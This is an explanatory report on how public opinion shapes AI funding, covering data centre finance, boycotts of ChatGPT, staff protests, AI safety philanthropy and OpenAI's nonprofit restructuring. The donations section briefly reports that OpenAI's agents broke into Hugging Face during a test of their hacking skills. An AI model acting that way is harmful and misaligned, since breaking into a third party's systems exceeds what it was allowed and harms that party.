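A builder is more exposed to local opposition than a lab because it often has one large project and a lot of debt. It typically borrows against a contract in which a technology company agrees to rent the finished building. Some of these contracts let the tenant leave if the building is late, according to the Hindustan Times article *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs*. If residents delay a project by a few months, the builder could therefore lose its tenant, and the lender could lose the contract that secures its loan.

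Lenders check for this before they commit. Karen Fang, who heads infrastructure finance at Bank of America, says she looks at whether a project is ready to go ahead as well as whether it is creditworthy, according to Dagens PS. Well-prepared projects should still get loans, while a developer without permits may have to pay more or give up.

The investment bank Jefferies has pointed to several other causes of the industry's problems. In June 2026 it found that developers had started building only half of the 24 gigawatts of data center capacity due to open in the United States that year, and had not begun as much as 80% of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028. ServerNews' *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД* lists zoning and permits among the reasons, along with grid connections, a shortage of workers and slow progress in signing up tenants. Jefferies also thought some investors had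 failed to allow for these shortages.

By November, Jefferies thought that spending on AI infrastructure might have peaked. It cited rising financing costs, doubts about returns, and an increase in what the largest cloud companies paid to borrow compared with safer borrowers. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had still more than doubled their capital spending in a year, to $202 billion in the third quarter, according to EdexLive's *AI investment cycle may have peaked, Jefferies warns* (2026). At that rate, they would spend about $808 billion in 2027, well below the $1.04 trillion that analysts expect.

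Local opposition adds to these financing problems, but no analyst seems to have measured how much. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, calls the backlash "more bark than bite, so far". Data centre capacity under construction grew by nearly 50% in the first half of 2026. She thinks projects due from 2028 are the most exposed, according to Asianet Newsable's *The AI Buildout Has A New Problem, And It's Not Nvidia*.

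For now, some investors seem to be moving money within the AI industry instead of taking it out. Altimeter Capital, an early investor in Anthropic, cut its holdings in AI infrastructure but asked for $5 billion of Anthropic's shares. This shift helps the labs only for a while, because they rent much of their computing power. If infrastructure builders have to pay more to raise money, the labs will eventually pay more rent.

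### Do customers leave?

Customers have kept buying AI even as their opinion of it has worsened. Earlier polls showed that many Americans use chatbots they don't trust. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and about $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, while opposition to data centres was growing quickly. The company's growth slowed in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz blames unpopular models, a policy on keeping customers' data and a strong rival product from OpenAI, and doesn't mention public hostility to AI.

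The best test of a boycott came early in the year. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without restrictions, but Amodei refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a term it had previously used only for foreign adversaries. At the end of February, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, which infuriated some OpenAI users.

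The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on February 28 as on the day before. Downloads of Anthropic's app, Claude, rose by 51% the same day. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to add wording against domestic surveillance to the contract, evidently because customers had embarrassed the company.

It is unclear whether deletions of the ChatGPT app cost OpenAI any money. A large percentage rise in deletions can still be a small number of people, and deleting an app doesn't cancel a paid subscription. The organisers of a boycott called QuitGPT claimed more than 1.5 million participants, but that figure included people who had only shared a message or signed up on a website. Even if all of them had left, they would have been about 0.2% of the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported at the time.

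OpenAI's sales kept growing in the months that followed. By October it was telling investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to a source cited by The Paypers. A lasting boycott may have slowed that growth, but it wasn't large enough to stop it.

Many people who left ChatGPT switched to Claude, so their money stayed in the AI industry. This is normal when a boycott targets one brand that has a close substitute. Bud Light lost about a quarter of its American sales after a boycott in 2023, and many of its drinkers bought other beer. Switching between chatbots can reward one company's conduct over another's without slowing AI as a whole, and it may speed up the company that gains customers.

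Business customers are harder to organise into a boycott than consumers. They appear to be Anthropic's largest source of revenue, and many have built its models into their own software, so switching takes time. A purchasing manager also has to justify giving up a tool that saves money. The Pentagon's decision threatened Anthropic more than any consumer boycott because the Pentagon was a large customer that could also pressure its contractors. Even so, Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the quarter when the dispute peaked.

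If many customers left, AI companies' finances would soon suffer. Anthropic charges mostly by use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, meaning it kept about $11 of every $100 in sales after running costs. If sales fell by 10% and costs stayed the same, only about $1 of that $11 would remain. Some costs would fall too, but a lasting boycott of that size would still take away much of the profit that Anthropic could spend on its next model.

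### Do staff leave, or refuse to join?

Engineers are harder to replace than investors or customers, so a few of them can have a lot of influence. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew its contract. But the Pentagon found other contractors, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

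OpenAI staff have put similar pressure on their managers. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over the Pentagon deal, which went ahead in its amended form. Later that year, employee protests persuaded Greg Brockman to drop a planned donation to Leading the Future. In each case, staff objected to a particular contract or payment, and none of the companies stopped training models as a result.

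These protests also may not reflect public opinion. An engineer who objects to autonomous weapons may have held that view for years, and may know far more about the subject than most voters. Public anger can make it easier for employees to speak out, but they could raise the same objections even if the public paid no attention to AI.

Evidence on recruitment is even thinner, and there seem to be no published figures on how many people turn down jobs at AI labs because of the industry's reputation. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. Those who moved were still building advanced AI. Some may have been drawn by Anthropic's reputation for safety, but the company was also growing fast and offering valuable shares.

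A lab could try to overcome a bad reputation by paying more. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. If each cost $1 million a year, which is only a guess, raising that by 10% would cost another $530 million a year. That is about 1% of what its cloud agreements will cost in an average year. The greater danger is that a few of the best researchers might refuse to work at a lab at any salary.

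Anthropic's flotation could make its staff more or less likely to leave. Thousands of current and former employees are now millionaires on paper, so they can afford to give some of the money away, and those still at the company can afford to quit if they disagree with it. Employees who are still due shares have a strong reason to stay. Anthropic lists the loss of key staff among its risks, but so do most companies that depend on specialists.

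### What do companies spend on their image?

AI companies are working hard to win public approval. In April 2026 OpenAI published policy proposals that included a four-day working week and a public fund to share AI profits with citizens. It also bought TBPN, a podcast friendly to the tech industry, and put it under its head of global affairs. Anthropic set up a think tank and a team to study AI's effects on jobs and society, according to Financial Radars' *Anthropic, OpenAI Try to Ease Public Anxiety* (2026).

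Anthropic has also made deals with consulting and software firms whose share prices had fallen because investors expected AI to replace them. Some of these deals raised the firms' share prices and gave their workers a reason to promote AI. Such deals may be more persuasive than advertising, since people who feared for their jobs now have something to gain, but they do much less to persuade people who will never work with the product.

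There is no sign yet that these efforts have improved public opinion. Opposition to local data centres rose sharply between the spring and late summer of 2026, after the April campaign began. Opinion might have been worse without the campaign, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether it changed anyone's mind.

The largest sums go to places where companies want to build. Amazon and Google have each announced about $1 billion for community investment. The combined $2 billion is about 1% of what the four largest cloud companies spent on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, so it takes very little away from AI development. It is also aimed at people who can refuse a permit. But Aliaga warns that bargaining over such benefits can make negotiations longer and more expensive, so a company may win a town's approval and still open its data centre late.

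## How do public attitudes affect donations and government grants for AI research?

Research into how AI could go wrong often earns no money, so safety-focused nonprofits depend on donors and governments rather than investors and customers. Most of the donations come from a few very rich people who worried about AI long before most of the public did, and public opinion has had little visible influence on them. It could have more influence on general foundations and small donors, but they give much less.

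### How much do donors give to AI safety?

Together, 13 funders expect to give about three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as they did in 2025. Their total would rise from about $566 million to $1.85 billion, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to funders from an online donation platform.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
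| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 72% | $1 billion | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | 0% | $250 million | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $200 million | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5% | $100 million | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | – | $100 million | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $64 million | 3% |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | 6% | $138 million | 7% |

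Many of these figures are estimates, and those for 2026 include money that funders have only planned to give. Manifund counts some money twice, because some funders give to others on the list. The totals also include some money for causes other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, for example, estimates that AI received 86% of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended in 2025. These problems are too small to change the conclusion that funding has grown fast and that one funder dominates.

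### Donors with their own convictions

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, advises donors and recommends grants. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2025, it directed more than $1 billion to all causes, including over $200 million from other donors, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

The table understates how much depends on Moskovitz, because he also gives through other funders. He is providing $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is providing the rest. Both men are also backing Lightcone Commons, one of the smaller funders.

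AI safety has relied on a few donors since its early years. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace its growth from a field funded by a small group of private donors in the 2000s to one dominated by Open Philanthropy. By 2023, Open Philanthropy had given it $330 million, which paid for research, conferences, fellowships and new organisations. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million.

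One advantage of this concentration is that a rich donor can support work the public has never heard of. Open Philanthropy, for example, was funding AI safety years before ChatGPT made AI a common subject of conversation. But Campos and Schiff point out that a field with few donors is exposed to those donors' risks. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried had promised large sums to AI safety, and when his exchange collapsed in 2022, that money disappeared, cutting the field's budget more quickly than any change in public opinion about AI could have.

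One funder's judgement can also affect the whole field. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI speed up AI development. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over safety. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant, and a public vote is unlikely to have resolved the disagreement.

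Campos and Schiff also worry that friendships and professional ties between safety donors and AI companies could make funders reluctant to support anything too hostile to the industry. Coefficient Giving has nonetheless funded scrutiny of the companies. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. But paying for an investigation is less hostile than paying for a campaign to shut a company down, so the worry may still apply to some grants.

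Public opinion doesn't seem to explain why the largest donors are giving more. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and will likely commit over $1 billion in 2026. Over roughly the same period, Pew's polls showed almost no change in public concern about AI.

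Coefficient Giving says the increase happened mainly because many experts now expect AI to transform the world sooner, and because it wants nonprofits to be ready for a wave of new donations. Neither reason depends on what voters think, but growing public interest may have helped indirectly by encouraging more people to start organisations worth funding.

Large donors worry about their reputations. In October 2026, SFF withdrew its recommendation of a grant to one researcher because it objected to his public statements. The organisation that runs SFF's grant rounds also says it doesn't want to fund work likely to inflame public debate about AI. As anger about AI grows, this caution could make it harder for the most aggressive campaigners to get money.

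Donors' own constraints also affect what they fund. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, a post Coefficient Giving published when it was called Open Philanthropy, says that Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, is not well placed to support some areas and organisations. When one foundation provides most of the money, a project that doesn't suit it may struggle to raise money even if the public likes it.

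### Do foundations and small donors follow public concern?

General foundations have many causes to choose from, so they have more reason than Moskovitz or Tallinn to notice what worries the public. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Mellon, launched Humanity AI and pledged $500 million to it over five years. Its priorities include jobs, education and democracy, which are closer to most people's worries than the possibility of AI escaping human control. At $100 million a year, the initiative would be as large as Macroscopic or Astralis, though much of its work would not count as AI safety.

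The Pro-Human AI Coalition brings together more than 50 organisations from philanthropy, technology, advocacy and research. One of its projects is developing campaigns with messages that move people "from concern to action". The coalition may therefore do more to make AI a prominent public issue than to increase research funding.

These initiatives appeared while Americans were uneasy about AI, which suggests that public concern influenced them. Their leaders may instead have become concerned by reading the same news as the public, without looking at any polls.

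Foundations can also fund uses of AI. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) reports that the Gates Foundation and Anthropic have committed $200 million to programmes that use Claude to screen possible vaccines and help health workers and farmers. Schmidt Sciences, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, funds both AI safety and the faster development of AI. Public hostility to AI might lead foundations like these to give more to oversight and less to projects that promote AI, without changing their total spending much.

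Public opinion probably affects small donors the most, because they tend to give when an issue is in the news. In January 2017, the American Civil Liberties Union raised about $24 million online in a weekend after President Trump banned travel from several mainly Muslim countries, compared with about $4 million online in a typical year.

AI safety funders are not set up to receive money in this way. Coefficient Giving is looking for donors who can give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview advises people who can give at least $1 million. Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund both seek donations from the public, but together they expect to distribute only about $12 million in 2026. That is 0.6% of the total in the table, and some of the $12 million comes from larger funders. People also give directly to campaign groups, so the true share from small donors is higher, but probably still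 small.

Coefficient Giving expects to commit $1 billion this year, which 20 million people would have to give $50 each to match. Small donors may matter more for the support they demonstrate than for their money. A group with 50,000 paying members can show a legislator that voters care about an issue, which a $1 billion foundation can't. Campos and Schiff argue that without a broad base of supporters, a movement has few people to join protests or call their representatives.

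### Did the Hugging Face attack increase donations?

The events of 2026 are a rough test of whether people give more after AI does something alarming. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Coefficient Giving made its $352 million of commitments in August. In September, the German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million over three to seven years, and the AI company Mercor announced a $5 million fund for safety research.

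Most of these commitments had other likely causes, although the timing fits. Coefficient Giving had been growing for two years, and its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new organisation called Resolution, was announced the same month as the attack. Donors were also preparing for the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. SFF's round far exceeded its estimate of $14 million to $28 million, but Moskovitz had joined as a second donor, which accounts for much of the difference.

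A funder can make a large grant quickly. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after its first conversation about the idea. So the attack could have affected giving in August, but nothing in Coefficient Giving's stated reasons for expanding suggests that it did.

A better test would show randomly chosen people a news report about an AI accident and show others an unrelated report. Researchers could then give everyone $10 and let them keep it or donate some of it to an AI safety charity. This would measure how ordinary people respond but reveal little about billionaires. Without such a comparison, the idea that AI incidents raise donations remains an inference.

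### What have people who got rich from AI promised?

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic itself plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, valued this stake at $100 billion if the company reached $2 trillion. At the $1.5 trillion it did reach, the stake would be worth about $75 billion.

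Staff have made pledges too. Anthropic offered its early employees a 3-to-1 match on donations, so a person who gave $1 million could direct $4 million to charity. Olson reports that about half of its employees take part in donation matching. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns 26% of the company. That stake was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025. The foundation gave away only $7.6 million in 2024. It later promised $25 billion without saying when it would give the money, and in March 2026 it pledged $1 billion over the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

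Much of that money is for other causes. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists medical research, jobs and community programmes among the foundation's priorities. The foundation's work on "AI resilience", the part closest to AI safety, also covers biological threats and the protection of young users. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of resilience grants, but by November 1 it had not published a list of them. Inside Philanthropy reported that by late September the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes.

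These donors may be more exposed to public opinion than Moskovitz or Tallinn, because their gifts also affect how people see their companies. The OpenAI Foundation's interest in jobs and children's mental health matches common worries about AI. An advisory board told it to consult communities about AI's effects on them before deciding on grants. Anthropic says it may use its new fund to help with AI's effects on employment. The companies might have chosen the same causes even if AI were popular, but unpopularity gives a company an extra reason to choose them.

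### How investors' enthusiasm could fund AI's critics

When investors pay more for Anthropic's shares, its founders and staff have more to give away, and some of that money may go to nonprofits that criticise AI companies. If public hostility to AI frightens investors, the share price will fall and those nonprofits may receive less.

A simple formula shows how large this effect could be. Let V be the company's value, f the fraction of it that donors have pledged, d the fraction of those pledged shares they give away each year, and s the share of the gifts that goes to AI safety. The money for AI safety each year is then:

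G = V × f × d × s

For Anthropic's founders, V is $1.5 trillion and f is about 7.5%. If they give away 5% of their pledged shares each year and a tenth of that goes to AI safety, AI safety would receive about $560 million a year, nearly as much as all the funders in the table gave in 2025. If the company were worth $1.3 trillion, the upper end of the range discussed after technology shares fell on November 5, the amount would be $485 million.

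The $75 million difference would pay for a lot of research, but the donors' choice of causes matters more. If they gave 2% to AI safety instead of 10%, the field would receive about $112 million, even at the higher share price. The 5% and 10% figures are only illustrations, because the founders have not said how quickly they will give or how much will go to AI safety.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of funding, about $40 billion a year, depends on two companies going public. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, similarly estimates that at least $37 billion a year will come from the leading American AI companies for all causes. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would double the field's expected funding for 2026.

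Both estimates are about what people intend to give. According to KSL, Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, thinks few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Moskovitz and Tuna say they want to give away most of their fortune as fast as they can, but it keeps growing.

A fall in share prices might not reduce grants straight away either, because AI safety has too few people to choose grants, and donors may already have more money than they can spend well. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years. It says a new employee at Coefficient Giving would probably handle over $30 million in grants in the first year, and perhaps over $100 million.

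The field's largest donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, also depend less on Anthropic than the new donors will. Forbes India put their stake in the company at $500 million, compared with about $21 billion in Moskovitz's personal fortune and their foundation. They moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to avoid suspicion of a conflict of interest. But a large part of Moskovitz's fortune comes from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, is spending heavily on AI, so a collapse in AI shares could still reduce his wealth.

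Money from AI companies could still make critics more cautious. A nonprofit that campaigns for a pause in AI development would be asking some of its donors to accept a large loss. Anthropic says its new fund won't pay for lobbying or political campaigns, which rules out many activities that could slow the industry. Anthropic also plans to keep much of its safety research inside the company.

Some funders try to avoid financial conflicts of interest. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving says it normally keeps no stake in the AI companies it invests in and donates the shares to a malaria charity, so it can't profit from its advice on AI policy. These rules help with independence, but following them means giving up money, which may be harder for a small nonprofit that needs to pay its staff than for a foundation.

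### Would voters pay for AI research?

Voters have more formal power over government grants than over any other form of research funding. In a May 2024 survey by Public First, a research company separate from the super PAC network of the same name, 34% of Americans called more government funding of AI research a bad idea, while 22% said it should happen now.

The same survey doesn't suggest that Americans wanted AI research to stop. In it, 35% called a ban on new AI research a bad idea and 22% wanted one now, almost exactly the same split as on more funding. Respondents could also say that a policy wasn't needed yet but might be later, and about half were open to more funding at some point. Many may have been wary of any big change.

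The question also didn't separate research that makes AI safer from research that makes it more powerful. Safety research might have received more support, since 59% wanted an international body to monitor AI safety and security, and 53% wanted the government to track data centres or chips that could be used for advanced AI. But neither of those questions included the cost. The survey is also more than two years old, so it is a poor guide to how voters would answer today.

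If public dislike of AI leads to cuts in research budgets, it could hurt universities and nonprofits much more than companies. A politician who wants to look tough on AI can vote against a grant programme with "AI research" in its name, and few voters would notice an immediate loss. A university lab that studies dangerous behaviour in chatbots might then have to lay off staff, while the companies that make the chatbots could carry on because they don't depend on grants.

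AI Forge, an American government programme for university research on understanding and controlling AI, offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million. Anthropic's flotation raised enough to pay for more than 50,000 of these awards. Cutting such a programme would save the government very little and barely affect the pace of AI development, but it would leave fewer independent researchers to check the companies' claims.

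Universities had good reason to worry about their grants in 2025, but dislike of AI was not the cause. The Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American university research, by more than half, while keeping the foundation's spending on AI at about the same level. AI was one of the few subjects the administration tried to protect. Congress rejected most of the cut.

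Governments have also continued to fund safety research while the public has been uneasy about AI. AI Forge, a joint programme of the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the American military's research agency, was still inviting proposals in November 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million whose backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Officials may support these programmes because voters want safer AI, or because the officials themselves are worried about national security, regardless of public opinion.

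Companies may make up the difference if governments spend less on AI research. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. Few universities could easily turn down such an offer, but researchers who accept it will depend on a company that profits from selling more AI chips.

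## Why do companies now far outspend nonprofit labs, and can public pressure change that?

In 2015 a group of technology investors and researchers set up OpenAI because they thought a nonprofit could lead the development of advanced AI. Within four years it was raising money from investors. Companies now spend so much more than nonprofits that public pressure has little chance of closing the gap, but pressure on OpenAI helped preserve some of its nonprofit's power over the company.

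### How large is the gap?

EleutherAI, a nonprofit lab known for its open models, had an annual budget of under $3 million in early 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent $202 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.5 million a minute. At that rate, they would spend EleutherAI's annual budget in two minutes. Some of their spending is unrelated to AI, but excluding it would not change the comparison much.

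Better-funded nonprofits are small by this standard too. Paul Allen endowed the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) with $125 million. In 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 another $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year. In June 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safer AI systems, with about $30 million in donations. Anthropic's cloud agreements will cost it around $50 billion in an average year, so $30 million would cover about five hours of that spending.

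Universities spread their AI spending across many departments, so the total is hard to calculate. One of the largest gifts was $350 million from the financier Stephen Schwarzman in 2018 for a college of computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Typical research grants are far smaller. In November 2026, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) divided $3.5 million among seven teams. In *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), the institute's directors argue that universities also lack the data and software engineers they need to train students to work on large models.

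### How did companies get so far ahead?

AI research used to be cheap. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, recalls researchers training models for celebrated papers on a laptop during a conference. By 2020, training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million. The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts the cost of a later OpenAI model at over $100 million and of Google's Gemini at $191 million. As a nonprofit, OpenAI received about $137 million in cash donations, which would cover training GPT-3 almost 30 times but is less than the cost of training Gemini.

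The Chinese company DeepSeek claimed to have trained a strong model for only about $6 million, a figure that covers the final training run but not the chips, salaries or earlier experiments. Some nonprofits could afford $6 million, although it is twice EleutherAI's budget. A nonprofit might be able to copy a recent model cheaply but still be unable to pay for the research behind the next one.

Companies could keep up with rising costs because they can offer investors a return. Suppose an investment in a lab either pays out k times the original sum after T years or pays nothing. An investor who wants an average return of r a year should accept if the chance of success is at least:

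p = (1 + r)^T / k

An investor who requires a 20% annual return over ten years, and who would get back 100 times the investment if the lab succeeds, needs only a 6% chance of success. That investor doesn't have to care about the lab's mission, but donors get nothing back, so they have to believe in the work.

Staff then moved to the better-funded companies, which have hired away EleutherAI employees at three or four times their old pay. Stanford HAI's directors mention reports that Meta offered top researchers packages of $100 million or more. One such package would fund EleutherAI for over 30 years. Researchers who don't care about money may still join a company for the computing power to test larger ideas.

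A nonprofit can partly make up for low pay with a mission people believe in. When OpenAI was starting out, co-founder Greg Brockman offered ten leading researchers jobs at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted. Ted Schmitt of Ai2 says a sense of purpose still helps with recruitment but "only goes so far".

Biderman says a prominent venture capitalist promised to raise $100 million for EleutherAI if it gave up its charitable status, and that she declined. Although the money was only a promise, the offer shows how much a change of legal form can be worth to a small lab. She also says foundations now ask how they can be sure EleutherAI won't "pull an OpenAI". If other funders feel the same way, OpenAI's move towards profit has made it harder for the remaining nonprofits to raise money.

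### OpenAI's change from charity to company

When OpenAI launched, Higginbotham (2015) reported in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* that technology companies and investors were to put $1 billion into it. OpenAI (2015) said in its announcement that having no financial obligations would let it focus better on benefiting people. The founders also expected progress to come mostly from top researchers' ideas and less from large computers, so it seemed a charity could afford the work.

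OpenAI received about $239 million, roughly a quarter of the $1 billion headline figure. Besides the $137 million in cash, OpenAI (2024) lists computing credits and discounts worth $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft and Google. Elon Musk, one of the founders, gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

By 2019 OpenAI thought it would need around $10 billion to build AGI, more than 70 times the cash donations it had received. It set up a company controlled by the nonprofit and capped what investors and staff could earn, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. The company soon raised over $100 million, and then $1 billion from Microsoft. There is no sign that public opinion of AI had much to do with this, since few people outside the field had heard of OpenAI.

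The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on the terms, explains that OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and that Sam Altman described the cap in 2021 as in single digits. By the formula above, an investor with a cap of nine times their money would need a 69% chance of success to accept, compared with 6% for the first investors. A low cap leaves more for the public if the company does extremely well, but makes it harder to attract money for a risky project.

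In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the business. The company would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit would hold some of them and run charitable projects in health care, education and science. OpenAI said investors at this scale "need conventional equity". Altman later said capped profits had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many competitors.

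### Who made OpenAI keep nonprofit control?

OpenAI couldn't easily make this change without the approval of the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, and OpenAI's stated purpose is to benefit all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 after reading news of the plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities with assets in his state, and the two coordinated their reviews.

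Campaigners gave the two officials arguments and publicity. In April 2025, a group of former OpenAI employees petitioned both officials to block the plan (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent Bonta a separate petition that month. The Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, also helped press California for an investigation.

On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision it said it had made after "hearing from civic leaders" and talking to both attorneys general (OpenAI, 2025). This is unusually direct evidence that outside pressure changed a lab's plans, although OpenAI needed both officials' approval and so had a reason to credit them. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that the coalition's petition contained "serious misconceptions",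 so the campaigners had evidently not persuaded the company.

OpenAI may also have had a defensive reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. A few days later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting powers to fend off a hostile takeover. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that includes a former OpenAI employee, cites this report and notes that founders often use such powers to protect their own position.

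The influence of ordinary voters is harder to judge. Both attorneys general hold elected office, so they had some reason to care what the public thought of OpenAI. But Jennings started her review six months before the petitions, and her legal duty would have been the same without them. Even without a mass movement, the campaigners probably made the officials' demands stronger and harder to ignore.

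### What did the pressure change?

The attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to object to a revised plan. The table compares that plan with the earlier arrangements, using Not For Private Gain's account.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full management control | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors and can halt releases |
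| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Limit on investors' profits | Yes | Not mentioned | None |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus profits above the caps | Reportedly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

The strongest new rule, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit's board can stop OpenAI from releasing a model even if the model passes the company's own risk tests. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also give California 21 days' notice before it weakens the nonprofit's rights.

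The effect of these powers depends on who holds them. When the deal took effect, only one of the nonprofit's directors did not also sit on the company's board, and OpenAI had a year to raise that number to two. Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

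Weissman's claim overlooks one attempt, in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman. Nearly all of the company's staff threatened to move to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it couldn't make the decision last because the staff and the main investor wanted him to stay. A committee that halts a release could face a similar revolt, although it would be asking for much less than a new chief executive.

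The nonprofit also gave up its claim to profits above the caps, which would have been valuable if OpenAI had become extremely successful. Those profits will now go to shareholders, of which the nonprofit is only one. In exchange, it received a right to additional shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or almost 17% a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public.

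None of this reduced OpenAI's funding. After OpenAI dropped its plan to separate from the nonprofit, Altman said SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment to invest up to $30 billion (The Decoder, *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control*, 2025). When the restructuring was complete, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft (Fortune, 2025). Investors were evidently willing to accept a nonprofit with a veto on safety, perhaps because they didn't expect it to use the veto often.

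### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who now owns a competitor, xAI, tried to reverse the change in court. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business, and asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and direct $150 billion to a charitable trust, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). If he had won, OpenAI might have struggled to keep the investors it had spent years attracting.

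The case went to trial in spring 2026. After three weeks of evidence, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support it (Michigan Public, 2026). She also dismissed his claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its promises.

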